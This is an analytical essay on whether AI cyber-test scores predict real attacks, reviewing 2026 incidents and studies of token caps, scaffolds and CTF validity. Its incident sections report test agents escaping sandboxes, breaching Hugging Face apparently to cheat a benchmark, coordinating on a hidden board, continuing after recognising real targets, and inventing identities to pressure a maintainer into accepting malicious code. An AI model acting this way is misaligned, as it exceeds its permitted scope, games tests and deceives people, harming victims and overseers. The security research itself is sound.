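Sophos and Stanford agreed to let agents attack their networks. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents also got into organisations that had not agreed to this, after tests of the agents' hacking ability went beyond the intended limits. Nobody had planted a weakness for these agents or told the victims' staff to let them continue, so two common objections to test results don't apply. However, nobody knows how often agents tried something similar and failed.

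### One success and an unknown number of failures

A confirmed break-in proves that an agent can break into a real system at least once, but calculating its success rate also requires the number of attempts. Suppose one agent attacks 100 companies, another attacks 10,000, and each gets into ten. Both produce ten news stories, but the first agent succeeds 10% of the time and the second 0.1%.

Failed attempts rarely become public. A company that blocks an intruder has little reason to announce it, and usually can't tell whether the intruder was an agent, a person or an ordinary scanning program. These unreported failures make agents look more successful than they are. Break-ins that the victims never notice have the opposite effect. Much of the evidence comes from AI developers, who can see misuse of their own services but not of an open model running on a criminal's computer. The second *International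 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites security analyses by AI companies when it describes the growing use of AI in real attacks.

Incidents involving test agents are better documented than crimes because testers usually keep a log of what each agent did. The logs can show how an agent got in and how far it went, but not how it would do against other targets.

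### Hugging Face

The most serious case began in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym on its own models with their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied them with software, and reached the internet from 8 July. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents had inferred that the site might hold the benchmark's solutions. The company believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

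The agents combined login credentials that users had accidentally exposed online with flaws in the way Hugging Face processed datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, the programs that handle this processing. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected machines). They also took private data and four private code repositories. They tried to change the company's source code, but no changes reached a product, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

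The target's defences included access controls, a private network and a system that used language models to sort security alerts, and they had some effect. Although other agents got further, one running GPT-5.6 Sol was refused wider access after it repeated another agent's attack and gained control of a worker.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the alert-sorting system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the last recorded action to 13 July, after the security team cut network access. By then the attackers had spent about two and a half days inside and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports.

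Much of this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes any day of the week, which suggests that slow response had been a weakness. If so, the case fits the earlier calculation that an agent's speed helps it mainly against slow responders.

OpenAI took longer to realise what had happened. Its monitoring had flagged agents scanning the research network on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed, including this one. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

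Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, about 1,200 of them found one another on a hidden message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. They shared stolen credentials and tools, so the result is one successful intrusion by a large group rather than 700 separate ones. A CTF score for one agent with a fixed token budget is weak evidence of what such a group can do.

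Stealth doesn't seem to explain why the agent went uncaught for so long. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. But the timeline lists about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. Even if Hugging Face could see only a fraction of them, a quick and attentive security team would probably have had many chances to catch the agent.

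This incident included much of what CTFs leave out. Without human direction, the agents chose a target for what it held, entered from outside, moved between machines, controlled them remotely and took data. This is the best public evidence that agents can enter a defended organisation from outside, though they were detected and it is only one case.

We can't tell from the breach whether a CTF score would have predicted it, because the main attacker was an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. A rough comparison is possible with GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved every Cybench challenge it didn't refuse, never solved Zero Energy, and had a much smaller part in the breach. We would expect these results from a model that is better at puzzles than at networks, but the comparison involves only a handful of agents.

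The main facts are unusually well supported. Hugging Face published its first account before anyone had identified the attacker, and OpenAI later found credentials among its agents' files that matched ones Hugging Face knew had been stolen. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, so the evidence for the warning signs in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI's own account.

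### Break-ins from misconfigured CTFs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude got into the systems of three real organisations. All six were CTF exercises in an environment run by Irregular. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

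| Model | Runs | What it reached | How the model responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's credentials and several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that installed its malicious software package, then more of one security company's infrastructure | Suspected it early on, then decided that everything was simulated |
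| Internal research model | 1 | A company's internet-facing application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Claude exploited weak passwords and services that required no login, among other weaknesses, but no complex flaws. These models could already solve much harder problems in CTFs, so the break-ins add little evidence of technical skill. But they show that an agent can get into some real organisations with far less skill than an expert CTF requires.

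Mythos 5 also faced a practical obstacle that CTFs don't contain. To publish its package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found an email provider that didn't require one. The package was online for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. The security company was an accidental victim, because its scanner automatically installed new packages to check them for malware.

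The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but nobody noticed any of them until Anthropic's review in late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had detected nothing. The lack of detection is poor evidence of stealth, because for most of the time the models believed they were in an exercise and had no reason to hide. It is better evidence of how closely the victims were monitoring their systems.

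Neither of the large numbers in Anthropic's account can be used to calculate a success rate. Claude gained access to a real system in six of 141,006 runs, or about four in 100,000, but in most runs it presumably had no reason to look outside the test. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it got into one, but scanning a target is much less than a full attempt to break in. Runs in which Claude attacked a real system and failed wouldn't be among the six, so the four Opus 4.7 runs don't show that the model succeeded every time it tried.

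OpenAI (2026) reports a very similar accident in one of Irregular's CTFs. A fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website through a basic flaw. It also found and used credentials for the site. Opus 4.7 reached its victim through the same kind of name clash. Neither company names the site, so both models may have attacked the same organisation. Irregular has also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same environment. Several reports from one faulty set-up are weaker evidence than the same number of unconnected cases, because they may involve the same easy targets.

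Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. The company has an obvious interest in that reading. The distinction matters more for assigning fault than for judging ability, because a password the model uses while mistaking a real system for a simulation would work just as well if the model knew the system was real.

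### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's incident in late July is different because AISI looked for out-of-bounds actions whether or not they succeeded. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

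Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These figures measure how often the models went out of bounds, not how often they broke in. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. Another person was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to make an attack server reachable from the internet but failed. AISI found no real-world harm from these incidents, but it thought several came close to causing harm because preventing it depended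 on people being vigilant.

The institute's monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, when it detected data leaving through an anonymity network that the agent had used to get around restrictions on the code-hosting site. The activity was contained within an hour, but it had begun on 25 July and so had gone unnoticed for as much as three days.

None of the four kinds of test compared earlier includes deceiving people, so this is rare evidence about an important way into organisations. It shows that a model may try to deceive people without being told to, which a CTF score wouldn't reveal. It isn't evidence that the deception works on careful people, and it involved too few people to show how well it would work on careless ones.

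Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code in two incidents. In one, automated systems ran its package without human review, and in the other, a maintainer read its contribution and rejected it. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the outcome depended heavily on whether a person reviewed the code first.

AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which may have made it more likely to look elsewhere. Attacking the wrong system was a common form of cheating in AISI's earlier tests, and appeared in about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

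### Campaigns that people directed

Criminals and spies have also used AI agents, usually with much more human control. The best-known campaign is GTG-1002, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. This is one of the few cases with even a rough count of attempts, although the count includes only activity that Anthropic could see.

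The attackers built software to coordinate the model's work on reconnaissance, writing attack code, planning movement through networks and handling stolen data. According to Irregular's summary of the case, people chose the targets, checked the model's results and made the key decisions. They had to check the results because the model sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist or misdescribed the data it found.

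GTG-1002 is good evidence that a model could help a skilled team in 2025, but weak evidence that the same model could have carried out the campaign alone, because nobody knows how many of its mistakes would have ended an attack if a person hadn't caught them. The agents in the Hugging Face attack chose their own target and adjusted their own approach. They were also newer and far more numerous, so the difference between the two attacks doesn't measure how much models improved in that time.

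Descriptions of criminal campaigns often don't make clear how much of the work people did. In its catalogue, MITRE labels the Mexican government breach "AI-assisted", which could mean that a model translated an email or that it ran most of the attack. Victims don't always know the details either. Hugging Face recognised that an agent system was attacking it, but couldn't identify the model or say whether the attacker had used a commercial service or an open model.

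### Laboratory skill or easy targets

These incidents can be read as evidence that skill shown in the laboratory carries over to production networks. Irregular took a cautious version of this view in late 2025, when it noted that the models doing well on its hardest private tests were also appearing in real intrusions. The 2026 cases strengthen this view because agents found unfamiliar weaknesses, combined them and reached valuable data on systems that no test designer had prepared.

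The opposing reading is that these breaches mainly show weak targets, badly configured tests and selective reporting. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* makes part of this case about the Hugging Face breach. It argues that the attacker relied mainly on exposed credentials once it could run code, and that its speed and autonomy were what was new. It therefore recommends long-standing defences, such as limiting each account's access to what it needs and replacing credentials often.

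The break-ins from Irregular's environment fit the second reading well. The connection was open by mistake, the targets had basic weaknesses, and the published cases are the ones in which the agent got in. The Hugging Face case fits it much less well. OpenAI's agents had to break out through a previously unknown flaw, then find a way into a company they had targeted for its data rather than because its security was weak. SANS is probably right that the later steps were familiar, but most human intruders rely on familiar steps too, and an agent doesn't need new ones to break in if it can carry those out unaided.

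None of this settles how agents do against well-defended targets, though events on OpenAI's own research network offer a little evidence. On 5 July the company took the compromised software server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had begun to get out again by another route. Blocking known routes wasn't enough, but these agents started inside the network, and OpenAI kept giving new ones the same difficult task.

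In other intrusions, agents failed when a person examined their work, an account lacked permission, or a security team finally cut the connection. No well-documented case among these involves an agent beating a security team that was alert from the start and responded within an hour. But nobody has counted how many such teams agents have faced, so the lack of a known success is only weak evidence that agents would fail against them.

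## Whether scores overstate or understate real capability

Some critics of cyber test scores think they overstate agents' real capability, because the tasks are well defined, somebody has made sure a solution exists, and no defenders are watching. Others think the scores understate it, because testers limit how much work an agent may do and real networks are full of weaknesses much easier to exploit than those in expert puzzles.

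*Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025), a review of 19 papers on AI-driven attacks, leans towards the view that scores overstate real capability, warning that CTF challenges may not fully represent real penetration tests. According to TechInformed, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without human help, because they run irrelevant commands, lose track of their position and fail to recover from simple errors. Jones, one of the ARTEMIS researchers, argued instead that benchmarks underestimate what models can do.

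In May 2026, AISI wrote that its token cap and simple scaffold artificially lower success rates. It added in the same post that its results don't establish how models would do against defended systems. A score can therefore understate what a model could do with more effort and still overstate its chance of breaking into a defended system.

### The effect of a token cap

Every test stops the agent at some point. Until late 2025, where it stopped hardly mattered, because an agent that hadn't solved a task early on usually got lost and didn't recover. But in March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reported that recent models productively used 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

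Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled, though doubling from 25 to 50 million takes ten times as many extra tokens as doubling from 2.5 to 5 million. Even so, a run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Kassianik and colleagues object that tests with generous budgets measure peak ability and ignore what each step costs in daily security work. That is a good reason to report costs, but paying $60 wouldn't deter someone who wants a company's customer records.

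A few months later, AISI's *More compute, more capability* expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The horizon of one slightly weaker model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. In February, AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A rise from 2 to 14 hours is nearly three doublings, so raising the cap increased the horizon as much as about 13 months of progress would at that rate.

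The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one because AISI had to extrapolate beyond the longest task in its suite, which takes 12 hours. The direction of the difference is still clear. For models released over the past year, the horizon also grew about 60% more steeply when AISI measured it with a budget of 50 million tokens.

Low token caps lower scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a 20-hour task takes roughly 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. AISI's rougher illustration, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, implies a steeper rise. No model completed the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, every model would have scored zero, including those that could take over the network.

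Even 50 million tokens may not be enough. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested ten models on 71 CTF challenges, and all ten were still improving at that limit. Three of five models were still improving at the 100-million-token limit on The Last Ones. The newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high average, short of the full 32 steps, so tokens were probably no longer its main constraint.

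The software in these tests told the agents whether they had completed the task, an advantage that a real intruder who copied the wrong database would not have. Nobody has run the cyber tasks without this feedback, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Extra tokens also let the agents take more actions, which cost only money in these tests but would give the defenders of a monitored network more to notice.

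Splitting a large token budget into many short attempts is a poor substitute for one long attempt. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies little between runs. If a task always takes about 10 million tokens, twenty attempts of 2.5 million each will all run out before solving it. Many short attempts help when success depends on luck, such as whether the agent happens to try the right web page early.

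### Scaffolds, refusals and human help

A plain scaffold might also understate a model's ability. AISI gained nearly ten points from two weeks of work on a scaffold, and GPT-5 scored almost three times as many points on Stanford's network with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect.

One study tested agents on 30 web challenges that had no published solutions. Its researchers solved all 30 by hand to see where an agent went wrong. GPT-5 ran in three scaffolds of increasing complexity, with three attempts per challenge. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, ran Opus 4.5 and had one attempt per challenge.

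| Agent | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5 with an evaluator that vets each action | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | $0.64 |
| GPT-5 with an evaluator and a planner | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | $0.59 |
| Claude Code | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | $1.26 |

The extra structure made GPT-5 cheaper and more reliable but didn't raise the number of challenges it could solve. Changing the model mattered far more, since the older GPT-4.1 solved only nine in the simplest scaffold. Although the four totals were identical, results on a single attempt differed. GPT-5 averaged 15 solves alone and about 18 with the planner. Claude Code did slightly better than the planner version, with 19, but cost about twice as much.

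Bouchari and colleagues conclude that the shared ceiling suggests fundamental limits in how models reason about security. Their analysis of the failures only partly supports this. Three of the 11 unsolved challenges required a browser, which none of the agents had, and the planner had correctly identified the flaw in all three. An attacker would have installed one. The researchers also limited every run of their own scaffolds to 50 steps or fewer. Other failures do look like limits of the models, such as missing a flaw in the logic of an ordinary business process. Still, the score of 19 of 30 challenges probably understates what even these 2025 models can do.

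The scaffold that does best in one study often doesn't in another. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports that the D-CIPHER scaffold scored 19.0% on NYU CTF Bench and EnIGMA scored 13.5%, and attributes the gap to D-CIPHER dividing work among three agents. When Lee and colleagues ran both scaffolds with the same set of models, EnIGMA did better. Using more agents can also be a sign that a run is failing. In *CTFExplorer* (2026), a test with many web targets, agents that got stuck tended to start more sub-agents without reliably improving their results.

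Refusals ruined GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score. They would also hinder an attacker, but how much depends on the attacker's persistence and choice of model. In a RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times. Someone running an open model with its safeguards removed wouldn't face those refusals.

Most tests also measure an agent working alone, although a criminal could help it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) notes that such tests offer limited insight into what people and AI can do together. Hack The Box, a security training company, has data from NeuroGrid, a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 did not. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as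 many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* adds that 73% of AI teams finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others.

These figures can't show how much the people contributed, because the contest had no comparable group of agents working alone. Teams also chose whether to use AI, so better-prepared teams may have been more likely to use it.

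### How long a negative result lasts

Tight budgets, missing tools and refusals mainly weaken negative results. A newer model can overturn even a careful negative result, and RAND's two studies show how quickly that can happen.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted security challenges that included three complete attack chains. Half of them had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The improvement in completion rates with AI was generally not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it.

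An effect can be real even if the result isn't statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI access for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. The trial was probably too small to show whether these differences were real. If each group had 40 novices and about half finished, the margin of error on the difference would be about 22 points either way.

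The later RAND test used the same challenges as this trial, and its agents solved every challenge in under an hour. Sperisen and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

The later study used newer models, and its agent ran commands itself instead of advising a person. Separating the effects of these two changes would require also testing the 2025 models in Claude Code, or people with a 4.6-generation chatbot. One model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so not every solve started from a clean system. Despite these limits on the comparison, the trial is still not a good guide to what a novice could do by spring 2026.

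Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about a month after the trial ended and three months before RAND published the results. The finding that the harder chains were out of a novice's reach was therefore probably out of date when it was published. The *International AI Safety Report*'s judgment about long attack sequences also soon became outdated. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, and the Astra models had solved Zero Energy by December.

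The horizon estimates suggest that anyone planning a network's defences can expect a negative result to hold for months at most. If the best model reliably completes two-hour tasks but not eight-hour ones, closing that gap would take two doublings of the time horizon, or about nine months at 4.7 months each. If the model failed because of a low token cap, a tester could overturn the result within hours by raising the cap and rerunning the same model.

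### The same flaws with and without a target

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* supports both sides of the argument. The companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real and valuable hack, and in 2025 tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. Working on one site at a time, all three models solved the same nine. Six cost less than $1 per success and the other three no more than $10, while the listed bounties for the real flaws went up to $27,500.

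This is good evidence that contest puzzles can be harder than flaws that matter in practice. GPT-5 solved nine of these ten challenges, but only a little under half of Cybench in the ARTEMIS researchers' tests. The comparison is rough, because the scaffolds differed and a challenge in this set counted as solved even if some runs failed. Still, the result fits the accidental break-ins during Anthropic's tests, where Claude got in using little more than weak passwords and services that required no login.

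On three of the nine sites, the agents succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. Wiz Research and Irregular consider such challenges solved because a run costs about $2 and a few repeats are unlikely to raise an alarm. Counting the best of several attempts is reasonable only if failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker.

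The researchers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the sites and asked them to find flaws anywhere on it. The agents jumped from site to site and were less likely to pursue a promising lead. They no longer found all nine flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Because the flaws were the same, a tester could truthfully report a 90% solve rate or a lower one, depending on how much of the search the agent had to do.

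The wider search was still easier than a real one, because every site had a flaw and a flag confirmed each success. Without flags, the agents tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings. If only one real site in 50 had such a flaw, and an agent found it half of the time, a success would take 100 runs on average. At $2 each, those runs would cost $200, which is still much less than most of the bounties.

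An agent can also miss an easy opening. While investigating a real incident at a Wiz customer, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A human investigator then took about five minutes to find an administration page that was open to the internet and still accepted the default login. The agent was handicapped because people had given it three directories from an earlier search, and it never looked beyond them. The investigator had also watched the agent fail and used a much longer list of places to look. The agent might well have found the page with better instructions, but a real attacker can also give bad instructions.

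*RangeFactory* (2026) measures how much sparse networks inflate an agent's score. It places the same attack chains in networks with different amounts of surrounding infrastructure, for a total of 1,148 ranges. For all four models, the rate of complete success was about 10 percentage points lower in the fullest networks than in the emptiest, and the agents made 51% to 74% more tool calls. Because the chains were identical, this isolates the effect of the added infrastructure better than a comparison of two unrelated ranges. However, the agents already knew which services and flaws to look for, so the added infrastructure might hurt an uninformed agent more.

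### Why the direction depends on the target

The table lists each bias, the best evidence of its size, and the kind of target where it matters more. The last column is a judgment, because nobody has measured these biases separately on both kinds of target.

| Bias | Effect on score | Best evidence of size | Matters more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defenders respond | Too high | AI defenders cut flags taken from 6 of 6 to none, mostly by hardening | One hardened target |
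| A solution always exists | Too high | No direct measurement | One hardened target, which may have no way in |
| Small, tidy network | Too high | About 10 points in *RangeFactory* | One hardened target |
| Memorised answers and shortcuts | Too high | About 12 points in one study of 1,056 flags | One hardened target, since old methods still work on weak ones |
| Tester picks the target | Too high | Fewer solves at 2 to 2.5 times the cost, from Wiz Research and Irregular | Thousands of weak ones, since a person can direct an agent at a single target |
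| Low token cap | Too low | Horizon of 2 hours instead of 14, from AISI | One hardened target, which takes longer |
| Basic scaffold | Too low | From no extra solves in Bouchari and colleagues to almost three times the points with ARTEMIS | Either |
| Refusals | Too low | 106 of 117 Cybench runs for GPT-5.6 Sol | Either |
| No human help | Too low | No clean measurement | One hardened target, since experts can't guide thousands of attacks |
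| Only one attempt counts | Too low | 30% per run becomes 83% over five | Thousands of weak ones, where failures cost little |
| Puzzles harder than common flaws | Too low | GPT-5 solved nine of ten realistic flaws but under half of Cybench | Thousands of weak ones |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be added up to give a net error. Whether a score is too high or too low overall can depend on the defenders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent scores 10% on an expert CTF suite, and a criminal wants to use it against one well-defended bank. With a larger budget, a better scaffold and expert guidance, its chance of managing the technical work might triple to 30%. If the bank's security team stops nine out of ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, the criminal's chance is 3% and the score overstates it, but if the team stops only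 one in three, the chance is 20% and the score understates it.

Suppose another criminal sends the same agent against 5,000 small firms, 250 of which have an opening as simple as a default password. These openings are much easier than expert puzzles, so the agent might exploit 80% of them and break into 200 firms, whereas applying the 10% score would predict only 25 break-ins. At $2 per firm targeted, the campaign would cost $10,000, or $50 per break-in.

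## Whether capture-the-flag skill predicts the work of human professionals

Employers were using CTF results to assess people long before AI testers used them. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) describes CTFs as playing a "quintessential role" in educating and recruiting security staff. If a high score is poor evidence that a person can do security work, it would be odd to treat it as good evidence that an AI agent can.

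No published study seems to have compared people's CTF results with how well they later did in penetration testing or a security operations center. Most of the existing evidence is self-reported. Wee, Bashir and Memon (2016), in *The Cybersecurity Competition Experience*, surveyed 89 security workers who had once entered a large contest. They said contests had taught them useful skills for their jobs, especially reverse engineering and analysis. But people who enjoyed a contest are more likely to answer a survey about it, and respondents can't know how skilled they would have been without competing.

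In a second survey, *Self-efficacy in Cybersecurity Tasks and its Relationship with Cybersecurity Competition*, Wee, Bashir and Memon questioned 195 past entrants, 88 of whom had security jobs. Entrants who felt more confident about security tasks tended to report higher contest scores (a correlation of 0.24), and more confident employees tended to be more satisfied with their jobs (0.32). The survey didn't measure how well they did those jobs, so it can't show whether good players do well at work. These two correlations don't establish a link between contest scores and job satisfaction either, since they are compatible with a correlation anywhere from −0.84 to almost 1.

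Practical certificates have the same problem. Candidates for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certificate attack machines in a virtual lab, much as they would in a long CTF. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, by Knowles, Such and colleagues, reviewed 74 security qualifications as they stood in 2015. Five, all from OSCP's provider, used only a lab exam, while 36 used only multiple-choice questions. The 153 practitioners surveyed thought multiple choice was the least effective method and lab exams were notably better. The researchers asked for opinions because they had no empirical data on which exams work.

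### What work-sample tests predict

The closest solid evidence comes from other occupations. In a work-sample test, an applicant does a piece of the job, such as welding a joint, and an examiner scores the result. Researchers judge such a test by its validity coefficient, the correlation between people's scores and a later measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating.

Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the coefficient for work samples at 0.54 in 1998, the highest of any single method they reviewed. Philip Roth and colleagues re-estimated it at 0.33 in 2005. Paul Sackett and colleagues kept that figure in a 2022 review and argued that researchers had often adjusted their results upwards by too much. They also cut the estimate for general cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31.

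If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the share of people in the top half on the test who are also in the top half at work is

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

where *r* is the validity coefficient. At 0.33 this is about 61%, and at 0.54 about 68%, compared with 50% if the employer ignored the test. That is a real gain for a firm hiring a hundred people. For a single applicant, a coefficient of 0.33 means that someone from the top half on the test still has a 39% chance of ending up in the bottom half at work.

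The adjustments that Sackett and colleagues criticised are meant to correct for range restriction. An employer sees only the performance of the people it hired, whose test scores are more alike than those of all the applicants. This lowers the correlation between scores and performance, even though the test is no worse. If the correlation among all applicants is 0.54, it will be about 0.36 among new staff when the employer hires only those in the top half on the test, and about 0.26 when it hires only the top tenth.

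Researchers can reverse this effect with the formula

*R* = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

where *r* is the correlation among the people selected, *u* is how many times more widely the scores spread among all applicants, and *R* is the estimate for all applicants. The formula assumes that the employer selected people on this test alone, which is rarely true.

A CTF is at best a partial work sample, because exploiting flaws is only one part of a penetration tester's job. It may even be closer to a school exam. The Dutch NCSC's *Effectiveness of CTF education* concluded that a jeopardy CTF differs from a written exam mainly in the wording of its questions. So 0.33 is a reasonable guess for CTFs, but nobody has confirmed it.

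### Aptitude tests for security staff

Armed forces have collected much of the data on security aptitude, since they test many recruits and then give them the same training. *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test* (Trippe, Moriority and colleagues, 2014) describes how the US military built its Cyber Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about computers and networks. Canali, Wind and Willford (2017) presented the US Army's results with it in *Cyber Selection Test Research Effort for U.S. Army New Accessions*. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022) covers Sweden's own test. For civilian work, the best source is a doctoral dissertation by Dreibelbis (2019), *From C++ to Conscientiousness*.

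| Source | People | What researchers measured first | What they compared it with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canali and colleagues | 2,139 soldiers | Cyber Test | Performance ratings | 0.33 |
| Canali and colleagues | 1,805 soldiers | Cyber Test | Final course grade | 0.41 |
| *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* | 27 conscripts | Swedish test | Course scores | 0.52 |
| Dreibelbis | 139 employees | Problem-solving skill | Supervisors' ratings | 0.29 |
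| Dreibelbis | 139 employees | Certificates | Supervisors' ratings | No relationship found |

None of these tests is a CTF, and the larger correlations are with course results. Even the US Army's performance ratings apparently came from fellow trainees at the end of a course. The raters were also generous. On their scale, 1 meant the bottom fifth and 5 the top fifth, so accurate ratings would average 3, but even the soldiers with the lowest test scores averaged 3.53.

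The Swedish correlation of 0.52 comes from only 27 conscripts, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.75. Range restriction adds more uncertainty, because all the conscripts had already done very well on Sweden's general enlistment test. Scores on that test spread 2.25 times as widely among all potential conscripts, and correcting for this raises its correlation with course scores from 0.22 to 0.45. The same correction would raise the new test's correlation from 0.52 to 0.81, but only 62 people took the new test, so nobody knows how much more widely its scores would spread among all potential conscripts.

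In both countries, general ability seems to have mattered at least as much as computer knowledge. The reasoning part of the Swedish test correlated 0.61 with course scores, while the computer knowledge part correlated only 0.12. In the American research from 2014, the Cyber Test correlated 0.64 with students' grades, but the military's general test of verbal and mathematical ability correlated 0.73. Courses reward general ability, though, and the Swedish researchers thought knowledge might matter more in exercises or in supervisors' ratings.

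The two studies that used supervisors' ratings reached different conclusions about technical knowledge. Dreibelbis found no significant relationship between technical knowledge and ratings, whereas Uhl, Burbelo and colleagues (2020), in *Predictors of Cyber Performance*, found that knowledge of the field was one of the two strongest predictors of performance in military cyber operations. The other was an interest in physical activities, which may reflect the army setting more than security work.

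Dreibelbis's result on certificates is weak evidence against OSCP. Most security certificates, unlike OSCP, are earned through multiple-choice exams, and everyone in the sample had already been hired, perhaps partly because of a certificate. The sample was also small. With 139 people, a study would miss a true correlation of 0.15 more often than not.

### What the job requires besides solving challenges

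Ilia Kolochenko, who ran a company that sells penetration tests, says in *Does the business of security ever become a game* that he would rather hire an experienced penetration tester than a CTF champion. He credits CTFs with developing stand-alone technical skills and exploitation techniques, but treats contest experience as a bonus when two candidates are otherwise equal.

His main complaint is that players stop once they have the flag. He describes penetration tests where the customer had paid for a thorough search, but CTF players used one flaw to get all the confidential data and reported only that, leaving out simpler flaws in the same systems. Other players ignored the agreed scope, and customers came close to suing them for attacking the wrong systems. Crashing a machine might lose a team some points in a contest, but it can cost a customer millions if the machine is a production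 system.

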